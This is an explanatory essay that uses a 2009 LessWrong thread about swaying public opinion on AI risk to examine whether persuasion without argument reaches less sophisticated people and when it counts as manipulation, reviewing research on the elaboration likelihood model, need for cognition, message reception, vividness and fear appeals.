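# Persuasion without reasoning: whom it reaches, and when it is manipulation

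## What was claimed, and what do the words mean?

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, feels or does by communicating with them, without force or threats. Sometimes it works by evidence or argument, and then it fails if the listener finds the argument bad. Often it works in other ways, such as through a frightening picture or the sense that everyone respectable already agrees. The idea that rulers keep power by these other methods is at least as old as ancient Greece, and Machiavelli recommended some of them (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). People still disagree about who can be reached by these methods but not by argument, and about when using them wrongs the listener. In May 2009 a handful of people on an internet forum argued about both questions, bluntly enough that their claims are easy to pick out and test.

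### The 2009 exchange

The forum was LessWrong, a site for people interested in reasoning and in the dangers of artificial intelligence. On 22 May a user called Roko (2009), in *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, asked how to change the opinion of millions of people about AI. The occasion was a website of essays on "friendly AI", the term of the time for AI that is safe for humanity. Its maker, Michael Anissimov, had tied it to a new Terminator film. (Skynet is the machine intelligence that tries to exterminate humanity in that series.)

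Roko doubted that essays would do much. Roko had talked to many clever people about the subject, and almost all of them found some reason to do nothing, even if the reason was only that they would rather talk about their new car. The suspected cause was that most people follow what everyone else does and don't work things out for themselves. Household environmentalism served as the main illustration in *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*: people recycle food containers and unplug phone chargers because these habits have become "socially accepted factoids". Most people, Roko wrote, "lack the mental faculties and knowledge" to follow an argument about carbon dioxide emissions per head, so they take their cue from the general climate of opinion and from outlets such as the BBC. (The wording that survives is a revision. Commenters objected to the harsher treatment of environmentalists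 in the original, and Roko rewrote it.)

Vladimir Nesov, another member, went further in a comment. He argued that people rely on complicated engineering to build bridges because they have learned from others that it works better than gut feeling. They may accept an expert's policy for the same reason while rejecting the assumptions behind it. But he thought they rarely let such methods change their own minds, so argument will "only convince smart people who are strong enough in rationality" to let reason reshape their attitudes. For everyone else he saw only "blind social norm and dark arts". "Dark arts" is forum slang for persuasion that exploits flaws in the listener's thinking.

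A user called derekz replied that, if dark arts were fair game, the hundreds of millions of dollars studios had spent on films like *The Terminator* seemed a good start. A stage show with a real robot might work even better, derekz suggested, if the robot did something shocking, such as seizing a human accomplice and nailing him to a cross, blood and all. derekz then added, "Or something less gross, heh." It is hard to tell how serious this was, because derekz also gave quite different advice in response to *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*. derekz told the forum's members that they had never made their case, and that people would start to be convinced if members said how likely a sudden runaway in AI ability was and how they had got from "possible" to "likely".

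Roko would not rule out the dark arts. The only problem Roko raised was practical, that robots were not yet advanced enough to look scary. Roko thought a demonstration with the latest military robots might have the intended effect in perhaps ten years.

Z_M_Davis then replied only with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whose essays gave rise to much of the forum's discussion. In it, Yudkowsky mocked people who gave him unsolicited advice to lie. He said they did not seem to be expert liars, since most of them saw nothing odd in suggesting it on "publicly archived, Google-indexed mailing lists". Davis had added the words "to lie" in brackets to make the subject clear. The mockery also applied to Roko, who had just considered the dark arts on a public website.

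The quotation comes from an October 2008 essay about people who urged Yudkowsky to win support by exaggerating, for instance by promising that superhuman AI would arrive sooner than he believed. He argued that someone who calculates that a lie will help counts only the consequences he can foresee, and that honesty protects him from the mistakes he cannot. A person who was honest but wrong can recover by listing the real reasons he changed his mind, whereas a liar has no true account to give of how his story changed. In *Ethical Injunctions*, a later essay in the series, Yudkowsky complained that the same advisers never mention the need to protect a lie from every truth, and every method of finding truths (a search engine, for example), that threatens it.

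Roko replied to Davis, "There's a difference between a direct lie and not-quite rational persuasion." Roko ruled out telling a direct lie about this kind of thing, and said that the people most persuaded by a gory demonstration of robots killing people "aren't clever enough to research stuff on the net".

Nesov then asked what "rational persuasion" means, and whether it requires that the listener can already change their mind by some procedure that everyone agrees is safe. He thought it would be more natural to teach people to reason and then give them the complicated case, but that this isn't always an option. He suggested judging a method by whether it brings the listener closer to the truth.

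### Three claims

Three separate claims run together in this exchange:

1. Argument does not convince less sophisticated people, but other means do.
2. The people whom a vivid demonstration moves most will not check it.
3. Persuasion that contains no lie is a different thing from lying.

A vivid demonstration here is any concrete, emotionally striking display of a danger, whether live, filmed or staged.

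The claim about argument is factual, and it has two halves, one of which could be true without the other. Someone might be unmoved by both argument and a horror show. The participants offered little evidence for either half. Roko's impression of how people who recycle came by their habits, even if correct, doesn't show how they would have responded if someone had gone through the arithmetic with them. Roko also drew the contrast too sharply. A person who believes what the BBC's science pages report is following others, but may have a decent reason to do so, much as Nesov's bridge-users do when they trust engineers.

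Success could mean changing people's opinions or changing what they do. In the most popular comment under the post, a user called mattnewport asked what good it would do to convince the public about AI if people responded as they had to environmentalism, by unplugging their chargers. Roko replied that public opinion had led to serious research and planning, and cited the Stern review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. Both assumed that opinion would shift, but they disagreed about what people would do afterwards. A method can easily change what someone says in a survey without changing what they do.

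The claim about checking is also factual, and Roko needed it to answer the objection that anyone in the audience could look the plan up. It concerns the people most moved, and the explanation given is that they are not clever enough. That explanation could be wrong even if the claim is right. In the comments on *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, a user called jimmy described telling a friend about the risks of AI. The friend was terrified, and asked how jimmy could live as normal instead of working on the problem. The friend then decided that he would rather stick his head in the sand, because his own chance of making a difference was small. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but the friend seems to have turned away for a reason, and jimmy allowed that the decision might be rational for someone who cares about only a few others.

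The claim about lying is different, because no survey or experiment could settle it alone. Whether persuasion without a lie differs from lying is a conceptual question, and whether that difference makes such persuasion acceptable is a moral one. Roko's reply moves straight from the first question to the second: there is a difference, and I wouldn't tell a direct lie. The natural reading is that Roko rules out the lie but accepts the gory show. But the difference could be real without making the show acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates conceptual from moral questions for this reason, and counts among the moral ones whether lying is worse than deceiving people by other means.

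### Lying, misleading, rational persuasion, manipulation

On the most widely accepted definition, lying is telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it is true. If the organiser of derekz's show told the audience that the robot was acting on its own, while knowing that a technician backstage was steering it, that would be a lie. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, not on whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. A campaigner who publicly overstates a danger because they sincerely overestimate it is mistaken, but is not lying.

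Misleading without lying means causing a false belief through true statements, selection, staging or implication. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him last night, and she wants John to conclude that she hasn't seen him. People can also mislead without words. A woman who wears a police uniform without being a police officer makes no statement, so on the standard definition she cannot be lying by wearing it. Joseph Ellin, in a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, describes the same kind of deception as true but misleading statements, actions that convey a false impression, and the deliberate withholding of information.

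So Roko was right about the concept, at least on the standard definition. Staging a robot's attack on an accomplice is not a lie, because the attack is not a statement. But it is doubtful how much that helps. Roko had just conceded that the robots of 2009 could not look scary. If the audience thought the show demonstrated what robots could already do, they would leave with a false belief, and the organisers would have caused it just as Mary caused John's. The case would be different if everyone understood that they were watching theatre. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky had already warned against presenting only one side of the story, which a speaker can do without saying anything false.

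Not everyone accepts the standard definition, either. Some writers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy count any intentionally deceptive message as a lie, even a true one, and others count any behaviour meant to create a belief that the communicator thinks is untrue. For them, Mary and the woman in the uniform both lied. Under the widest definition, there is much less difference between a direct lie and the kind of show that derekz had in mind. The narrow definition is more useful here because it separates the question of whether the persuader said something they believed false from the question of whether they tried to make anyone believe something false.

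Rational persuasion offers evidence or argument, and works only if the listener finds it good. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, says that the persuader succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's own rational examination, and that the persuader's goals are transparent. This partly answers Nesov, because the listener needs no certified method for changing their mind, only the chance to examine what is offered and reject it. The best example in the thread is what derekz asked for, a stated probability of a sudden runaway in AI ability together with the steps that led to it, so that a reader who disagreed with a step could say which one.

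Persuasion without reasoning is persuasion whose effect does not depend on the listener weighing evidence or argument. It can work through fear, imagery, or the wish not to be the only person on the street who doesn't recycle. Roko called the kind that involves no direct lie "not-quite rational persuasion", a name that leaves open whether it is manipulation.

Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that is in some way faulty. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to give up her plan and has run out of reasons to offer her, so he tries to make her doubt her own judgment and rely on his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this among ten tactics that people would ordinarily call manipulative, along with guilt trips, nagging, and heightening someone's fear of the option they prefer. Without the word "faulty", the definition would also cover wearing a suit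 to a job interview, since one day's suit is poor evidence of what its wearer is like the rest of the year. Rival accounts disagree about what makes the influence faulty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

### Three things that "sophistication" can mean

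Both factual claims depend on a difference between people that the participants never defined. They wrote of people who were "smart", "clever", or "strong enough in rationality". The looser word "sophistication" covers all of these descriptions and refers to three separate things: the ability to reason, the inclination to think hard, and knowledge of the subject.

We can't say which of two people is more sophisticated without specifying the sense of the word and the subject. A physician with no interest in politics may be able to read a report of a drug trial, notice that the control group was too small, and change what she prescribes. But she knows almost nothing about pensions and doesn't care to learn, so when a leaflet about pension reform arrives, she looks at the photograph, sees which party sent it, and recycles it. Her neighbour, a retired bus driver, might do worse than she would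 on a test of logic, but he has followed every pension debate for thirty years and reads the leaflet closely, twice.

The participants shifted between these senses. Roko's phrase "mental faculties and knowledge" combines ability and knowledge. Nesov asked for smart people who let reason reshape their attitudes. That takes both ability and a willingness to be moved by an argument once they have followed it, and the willingness is closer to inclination than to intelligence. The remark about people not clever enough to research things on the net treats checking as a test of ability, but typing a question into a search engine takes very little ability. It takes the wish to know, and perhaps enough knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one.

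The remedy depends on which sense is meant. If people lack knowledge, someone can supply it. If they lack the inclination, they will leave a more careful argument unread too, unless the subject comes to matter to them. Nesov's conclusion starts to look unavoidable only if people lack the ability, and even then a simpler argument might be enough. The discussion began with acquaintances who heard about the danger and changed the subject to their new car, and Roko described them as clever people.

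## Do people who think less about a message respond to different things in it?

A clever person who hears about a danger and goes back to talking about a new car could have weighed the argument but didn't. Psychologists have a well-developed account of what persuades people in that state, called the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo worked out around 1980. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking a message through.

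### Two routes to a changed mind

In this model, how closely someone examines a message depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated if, for example, the subject affects them or they enjoy puzzles. They are more able if they know enough to judge what the speaker is saying and aren't distracted by, say, a television in the same room.

A listener who has both the motivation and the ability to think about a message goes through its arguments and forms her own thoughts about each one. If the arguments are good, most of those thoughts are favourable and she moves towards the speaker's position. If they are bad, she mostly thinks of objections, and stays where she was or moves away. Petty and Cacioppo called this the central route to persuasion.

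Now suppose she is tired, or the subject is nothing to her. She may still come away with an opinion, but she takes it from some cue that needs little thought, such as the speaker's credentials or good looks. Sometimes association is enough, and earlier experimenters had shifted attitudes by linking a position with food or with pain. This is the peripheral route. (Reviewers at the time had concluded that opinions formed this way also fade sooner.)

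In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) expected the route to depend not only on personality but also on distraction, repetition of the message, and how many other people share the job of judging it, so the model doesn't sort people into two kinds. They quoted earlier researchers' remark that it may be irrational to scrutinise every unwelcome message one meets in a day, since nobody has the time. The model is therefore consistent with Nesov's claim that argument does little for some listeners, but it includes nearly everyone among those listeners on most subjects.

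### An exam next year, or in ten years

Petty and colleagues tested this on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who took part for extra credit. The students believed that the university's new chancellor wanted ideas for policy changes, and that they were rating the sound quality of recorded proposals that a campus radio station might broadcast. Each student sat in a cubicle with headphones on and heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

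The researchers varied three things. They told half the students that the changes would come the following year, and the other half that they would come in ten years, long after the students would have left. They attributed the proposal either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. They also gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones of the same length. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had had to take a similar exam and now held a prestigious academic job.

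These were the average attitudes to the exam afterwards, in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable:

| What the student heard | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

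Among students who thought the exam might come next year, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 on average, while the source of the arguments made a difference of only about 0.1. Among students who thought it was ten years off, arguments from the Carnegie Commission were more persuasive than those from the high school class by about 0.7, and strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by only about 0.3. The differences of 0.1 and 0.3 were not statistically significant.

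The students in the two columns came from the same introductory psychology course. The only difference between them was a sentence about dates, which was enough to change what they responded to. The quality of the arguments made little difference to the opinions of students with no stake in the exam, even though they could list as many of the arguments afterwards as students with a stake. How many arguments a student remembered had almost no connection with how far they agreed.

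This supports the idea that inattentive people respond to other things, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that those things win people over. Petty and colleagues also asked 18 students who had heard no recording what they thought of such an exam, and their average was −0.18. Only two of the eight groups were significantly more favourable than that, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam that might affect them, so the only persuasion the experiment clearly detected came from argument. The Carnegie Commission's name made inattentive students more favourable than a high school class did, but not clearly more favourable than the students who had heard no recording. Some of the gap between the two sources may have come from students marking the school class down. It would still be wrong to conclude that the famous name did nothing, because with about eighteen students in a group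 the experiment could easily have missed a real effect (0.40 is well above −0.18).

The pattern appears in advertising as well as exams. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by famous athletes or by ordinary citizens. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students who had a reason to care about the product, and the endorsers' fame mattered more to the rest.

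People can care about a subject for different reasons, however. Johnson and Eagly, who reviewed this research, argued that three traditions of work on "involvement" had defined it differently. A student who may have to sit an exam has a practical reason to find out whether the exam is a good idea. Someone who has spent ten years defending a position in public also cares about the subject, but there's no reason to expect them to judge opposing arguments more fairly as a result. Outside the laboratory, people who care about a subject also usually know more about it. The Missouri students all had the same background knowledge, so their results are better evidence about motivation than about ability.

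### Isn't an expert's word a kind of evidence?

Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory at about the same time, the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing is much like the central route. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes another such rule, "length implies strength". If good cases have tended to be long, a listener may come to treat length as a sign of quality. The peripheral route is broader than heuristic processing because it also includes attitude changes caused by association with food or pain, which are not inferences.

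In her first experiment, Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. People with a stake in the subject changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. People without a stake were more persuaded by the likable speaker, regardless of the number of arguments. In a second experiment, people without a stake were more persuaded by one argument from someone likable than by five from someone unlikable.

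Petty and colleagues saw a flaw in the first of these experiments. A listener can notice that there were six arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number itself might have been a cue. They therefore kept the number at eight and varied the arguments' quality.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) objected to dividing persuasion into two routes. In their view, cues and arguments are both evidence, and people reason from both in the same way, using a background belief to connect the evidence to the conclusion. "A Princeton professor's commission recommends this exam" supports the exam if you believe that such commissions are usually right. "Scores rose where universities brought in the exam" supports it if you believe that the scores measure something worth having.

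If they are right, the 1981 experiment has another possible explanation. The students learned the source in a phrase or two but heard eight separate arguments, each with its own elaboration. Students with little reason to concentrate may simply have used the evidence that was quickest to use. A side result of the experiment fits this explanation fairly well. When Petty and colleagues asked students to rate how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11, those who had heard strong arguments gave an average of 7.6 and those who had heard weak ones gave 4.9. Describing the source as expert had a smaller effect (6.8 against 5.7). The students seem to have treated good arguments as evidence that the author was an expert, which is hard to reconcile with a clean separation between arguments and source.

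The objection doesn't overturn the main finding, because students with no stake in the exam were still poor at giving a statistic more weight than a story about a friend. But it does change how we should describe them. Someone who defers to the Carnegie Commission has a reason, if a brief one, just as Roko's recyclers had some reason to believe the BBC. So some persuasion on the peripheral route does involve reasoning. Likability is a better example of persuasion without it, since a pleasant manner is poor evidence that an exam will raise standards.

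*The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information on social media*, a 2026 review, found that expert sources had a small average effect of 0.20 standard deviations. It combined 16 estimates from 10 papers. The estimates varied enormously, and the margin of error for the average ran from just above zero to 0.39. The average doesn't separate attentive readers from inattentive ones, so expertise may matter a good deal more to some readers than to others.

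There is also evidence that people notice argument quality when accuracy is not their main concern. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, a 2022 experiment on shower foam, first put some participants in a frame of mind for accuracy and others in one for feeling connected to people. Everyone then read strong arguments for some features of the foam and weak arguments for others. The accuracy group rated the well-supported features 2.6 points higher than the badly supported ones, and the other group rated them 1.9 points higher. Ratings shifted by only half a point depending on whether the recommendation came from warm but less competent people or from competent but colder ones.

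### People who don't enjoy thinking

All of these experiments varied the situation, but the 2009 claim was about kinds of people. The closest test of that claim uses need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking.

Cacioppo, Petty and Morris ran the classic study in 1983. They invited students who scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, and had them read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams at their own university. Strong arguments were more persuasive to both groups, but the difference was larger among those who enjoyed thinking. This interaction between argument quality and need for cognition had an effect size of 0.17, meaning that it accounted for roughly 17% of the variation in students' answers. That is a big effect, but the study had only a little over a hundred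 participants. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook summary of the result, describes the low scorers as "less sensitive to argument strength", which is a much weaker claim than saying that arguments cannot persuade them.

Three decades later, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the exam study with 2,365 students. It was one of ten known effects they tested in *Many Labs 3*, at 20 sites in the United States and Canada, to see whether psychology experiments turn out differently at the start and end of a university term. Strong arguments again did better than weak ones, but by far less than in 1983 (0.033 on the same measure, down from 0.59). The interaction did not reappear; its estimated size was 0.00005, with a margin of error that ended at 0.002. Students who disliked thinking told strong arguments from weak ones about as well as everyone else did.

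Ebersole and colleagues considered several possible explanations for this result. They had used a six-question version of the need for cognition scale, which is less reliable than the original 34 questions, but they doubted that this alone could hide an effect in so large a sample. Comparing only the top and bottom thirds, as in 1983, didn't produce the interaction either. They also considered whether the strong and weak arguments were too similar to reveal a difference between people. If so, the interaction should have been larger at sites where the arguments' strength made more difference, but if anything it was smaller there.

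Petty and Cacioppo replied in print that the procedure had other limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested some of these. They found the interaction with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs procedure, which seemed to vindicate the original finding.

The same year, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, ran both procedures at nine sites with 1,219 people in all. The revised procedure produced the interaction again, this time with a large sample, so the 1983 finding was not simply a fluke. But the effect was much smaller, at 0.025 on a scale where the 1983 result comes to about 0.2. The comparison is rough, because picking out the top and bottom thirds makes an effect look bigger than it is across a whole population. They also could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one, because the difference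 between the two was not statistically significant. It was also smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated. They still recommended the revised version for future work, with large samples.

Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that a failed replication adds little to theory if it has several possible explanations, for instance because a questionnaire may not measure the same thing in a new group of people. That is a fair objection to the 2016 attempt, in which students filled in a six-question scale among many unrelated tasks. It is much less persuasive against the 2017 study, which used the procedure that the model's defenders had designed and still found only a small effect. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only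 the 2016 attempt and records its outcome as "mixed".

People who get less enjoyment from thinking are probably slightly less sensitive to the quality of an argument. They are not necessarily harder to persuade, because they are less impressed by a good case but also less put off by a poor one. A campaigner with strong arguments therefore does slightly worse with them than with other people, while one with weak arguments does slightly better.

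Need for cognition measures how inclined people are to think, and they can override that inclination. According to *Need for Cognition*, an encyclopedia article on the measure, people who score low think as much and as well as anyone when the situation strongly calls for it. Ability may matter separately from inclination. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (2024) reports two experiments, with 355 and 725 people, on how much people changed their attitudes after a news story they had read was corrected. The amount of change was related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but not to need for cognition. A correction differs from an argument about exams, but the result is a reason not to treat being smart and liking to think as one trait.

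### A message has to arrive first

The Missouri students heard the message through headphones. In nearly all experiments of this kind, the researchers make sure the message reaches everyone and then measure who accepts it. Outside the laboratory, people who pay little attention to a subject mostly don't hear messages about it.

The political scientist John Zaller built this into a model of public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), developing an earlier idea of the psychologist William McGuire. For a message to change someone's mind, they have to receive it, which means both coming across it and understanding it, and then they have to accept it. So:

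chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

The two chances tend to run in opposite directions. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They also know more that they can set against a message, and are quicker to notice when it conflicts with what they already believe or with the side they support. People who follow politics very little seldom receive a message, but when they do they have little to resist it with. Here are some invented numbers for a message that meets opposition:

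| Political awareness | Receives it | Accepts it once received | Changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The least aware people accept nine out of ten of the messages they receive, yet they are the least likely to change their minds because they receive few. People in the middle are twice as likely to change as either of the other groups, because they hear a fair amount and can't easily dismiss it. A campaigner who quickly persuaded a few unaware people would be wrong to conclude that unaware people as a group are the easiest to persuade, since that is true only of those who have been reached.

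When a message meets no organised opposition, the most aware people, rather than the moderately aware, can be the most likely to change their minds. Suppose even well-informed people have heard little against it, and everyone who takes it in accepts it nine times in ten. The chances of change are then 0.18, 0.54 and about 0.86 for people of low, middle and high awareness. An unfamiliar warning that no political party has yet taken a side on may be closer to this case.

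How steeply acceptance falls has to be measured, and the table's drop from 0.90 to 0.20 may be too large. Coppock (2016) analysed 20 experiments in which people received political information, and looked for groups whose views moved in the opposite direction. He found none, whether he divided people by demographics, prior attitudes or both. He didn't divide them by political awareness, so his results can't supply the figures in the table's middle column, but they are evidence against the idea that informed people harden their views whenever they hear the other side.

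If a message reaches almost everyone, the least aware become the easiest to move. Suppose the acceptance figures stay as they are in the table, but 90 per cent of the least aware receive the message, along with 95 per cent of the middle group and all of the most aware. The chances of change are then 0.81, 0.57 and 0.20. A robot nailing a man to a cross on the evening news might well reach that many people, but Zaller's formula doesn't require the message to be shocking. The least aware accept it because they have nothing to set against it, and they would accept an argument for the same reason, provided that it reached them and was simple enough for them to understand.

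## How much do vivid demonstrations, fear and stories move people?

derekz's stage show would have combined several things that people expect to be persuasive. The robot would have stood right in front of the audience, the violence would have frightened them, and there would have been a story with a killer and a victim. Researchers have mostly tested vividness, fear and stories separately, and in much milder forms, such as a leaflet with a photograph on it. On average each of them makes a message more persuasive, but not by much.

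### Vivid detail

Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross (1980) called information vivid if it holds the attention and excites the imagination, because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, or close to us in time or space. A photograph of a tumour is vivid in this sense, but a death rate isn't.

The usual explanation of why vividness should persuade is that vivid events are easier to remember, and people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Someone who had watched a robot kill a man would remember it for years, but might soon forget an estimate of how likely such a death was. If a friend later asked how dangerous robots were, the killing would come to mind first.

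Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all". They attributed much of the confusion to the many ways experimenters had made messages vivid. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often makes no difference to people's attitudes, and added that it can make them either more or less favourable.

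Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) offered an explanation for why nearly everyone believes vivid messages are more persuasive. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, even though the vivid messages had not changed their own attitudes any more. If the researchers are right, campaigners who watch a shocking film and feel sure it will win people over may be making the same mistake.

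Vivid detail can also make a message less persuasive. In Frey and Eagly (1993), students who heard a recorded editorial full of concrete detail agreed with it less than students who heard an abstract version. Frey and Eagly's explanation was that the colourful parts took up some of the listeners' limited attention and distracted them from the point. After the robot show, someone might wonder how the nails worked and whether the man was an actor, and never consider the claim that future machines could be hard to control.

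Later researchers therefore separated vivid detail that conveys the point from vivid detail that merely accompanies it. A film of a robot ignoring the order to stop would convey the point about control, while the blood would mostly accompany it. The distinction is sensible, but so far it has explained little of the disagreement between experiments. In *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, Blondé and Girandola (2016) combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found no clear difference between the two kinds of detail.

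Those experiments compared vivid messages with duller versions, for instance a photograph with a scientific diagram. On average, the vivid versions made people's attitudes to the message's recommendation 0.31 standard deviations more favourable and their intention to act on it 0.39 standard deviations stronger. A difference of 0.31 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the vivid version would have the more favourable attitude about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if vividness made no difference.

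Even that may be an overestimate. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They had also left out experiments whose authors reported finding no significant effect but didn't give the averages needed to calculate one, and leaving out failures tends to make an effect look bigger. They thought it unlikely that journals' preference for positive results had distorted their figures, but their statistical test came close to detecting a distortion.

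The topic also seems to matter, in a way that makes the robot show less promising. Vividness improved attitudes more when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as HIV testing. The figures that Blondé and Girandola list for individual experiments have a simple average of about 0.66 for the eleven on pleasant topics and 0.23 for the fifteen on unpleasant ones. In six of those fifteen, the vivid message did worse than the dull one, though usually by very little. Kisielius and Sternthal proposed that vividness strengthens whatever thoughts the subject already brings to mind. This could explain the difference, since strengthening unwelcome thoughts may not make anyone like the message more.

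The evidence on memory is mixed too. The effect was larger in experiments where people remembered more of the message, but only eight experiments allowed this comparison for attitudes. Shedler and Manis (1986) found that photographs made arguments easier to recall and also influenced people's judgments, but their analysis suggested that the easier recall did not cause the influence on judgments.

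These findings don't show whether vividness works better on less sophisticated people. Blondé and Girandola tested ten possible influences on the size of the effect, but not education, reasoning ability or need for cognition. Thirty-five of the 43 samples consisted of students, so there wasn't much variety in education. An experiment by McGill and Anand (1989) is very weak evidence against the 2009 picture, since it contributes just 30 people to the total. In it, vivid information had more influence only when people were told to think about it carefully.

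### Fear

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade listeners by describing something that threatens them. Researchers have argued for decades about whether frightened people do what the message recommends or just stop listening. The communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain when each happens with her extended parallel process model, published in 1992.

In this model, a listener first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she then considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she could manage it. For example, if the threat is tetanus and she believes that the vaccine works and that she can get to the clinic, she deals with the danger by getting vaccinated. If she thinks nothing would help, or that she couldn't do it, she deals with her fear instead,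 perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

The friend jimmy terrified in 2009 fits this account fairly well, because he believed in the threat but saw almost nothing he could do about it.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.35. If half of the comparison group favoured getting vaccinated, about 61 per cent of the frightened group would. That increase is well worth having in a vaccination campaign, but the message would not change most people's views.

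The size of the effect depended on what the message contained and what it asked for:

| Type of message | Average effect | Margin of error | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that people can act, or that acting works | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
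| Stresses how bad the harm is, but not the listener's own risk | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses both | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Uses text | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 93 |
| Uses pictures or video | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 73 |

Messages that reassured people about what they could do had effects twice as large, as Witte's model would predict. Chu (1966) found the same pattern within a single experiment. The effect of fear on behaviour was 0.36 when the message gave people little reason to think the remedy would help, 0.52 when it gave them some, and 1.71 when it gave them a lot, with more than 200 people at each level.

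But the evidence gave less support to the model's prediction that frightened people with no remedy turn away. If they did, messages without any reassurance should have had no effect or even backfired, but on average they still worked. Some earlier reviewers had found that fear had no effect or a harmful one, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, recommendation or audience for which it made things worse overall. Their results are averages, so some people in those experiments may well have reacted as jimmy's friend did.

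The table doesn't prove that adding reassurance to a given message would double its effect, because most of the comparisons are between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. In the last four rows, the margins of error overlap, so the differences could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that pictures and video frighten people into agreement better than text does, though people planning a robot show would have expected them to.

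There is also little sign that very frightening messages work better than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the two on the same subject in 21 samples, and the very frightening messages did 0.05 worse, a negligible difference. The margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest advantage for either is still possible. On this evidence, derekz's "something less gross" might have worked about as well as a crucifixion.

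A robot attack on stage also lacks much of what seems to make fear appeals work. It would show a terrible harm, but not that anyone in the audience was at risk. It also isn't obvious what the audience could do afterwards, whereas a health appeal can recommend a vaccine. Most of the experiments dealt with health, and only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, but with so few samples it could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.45.

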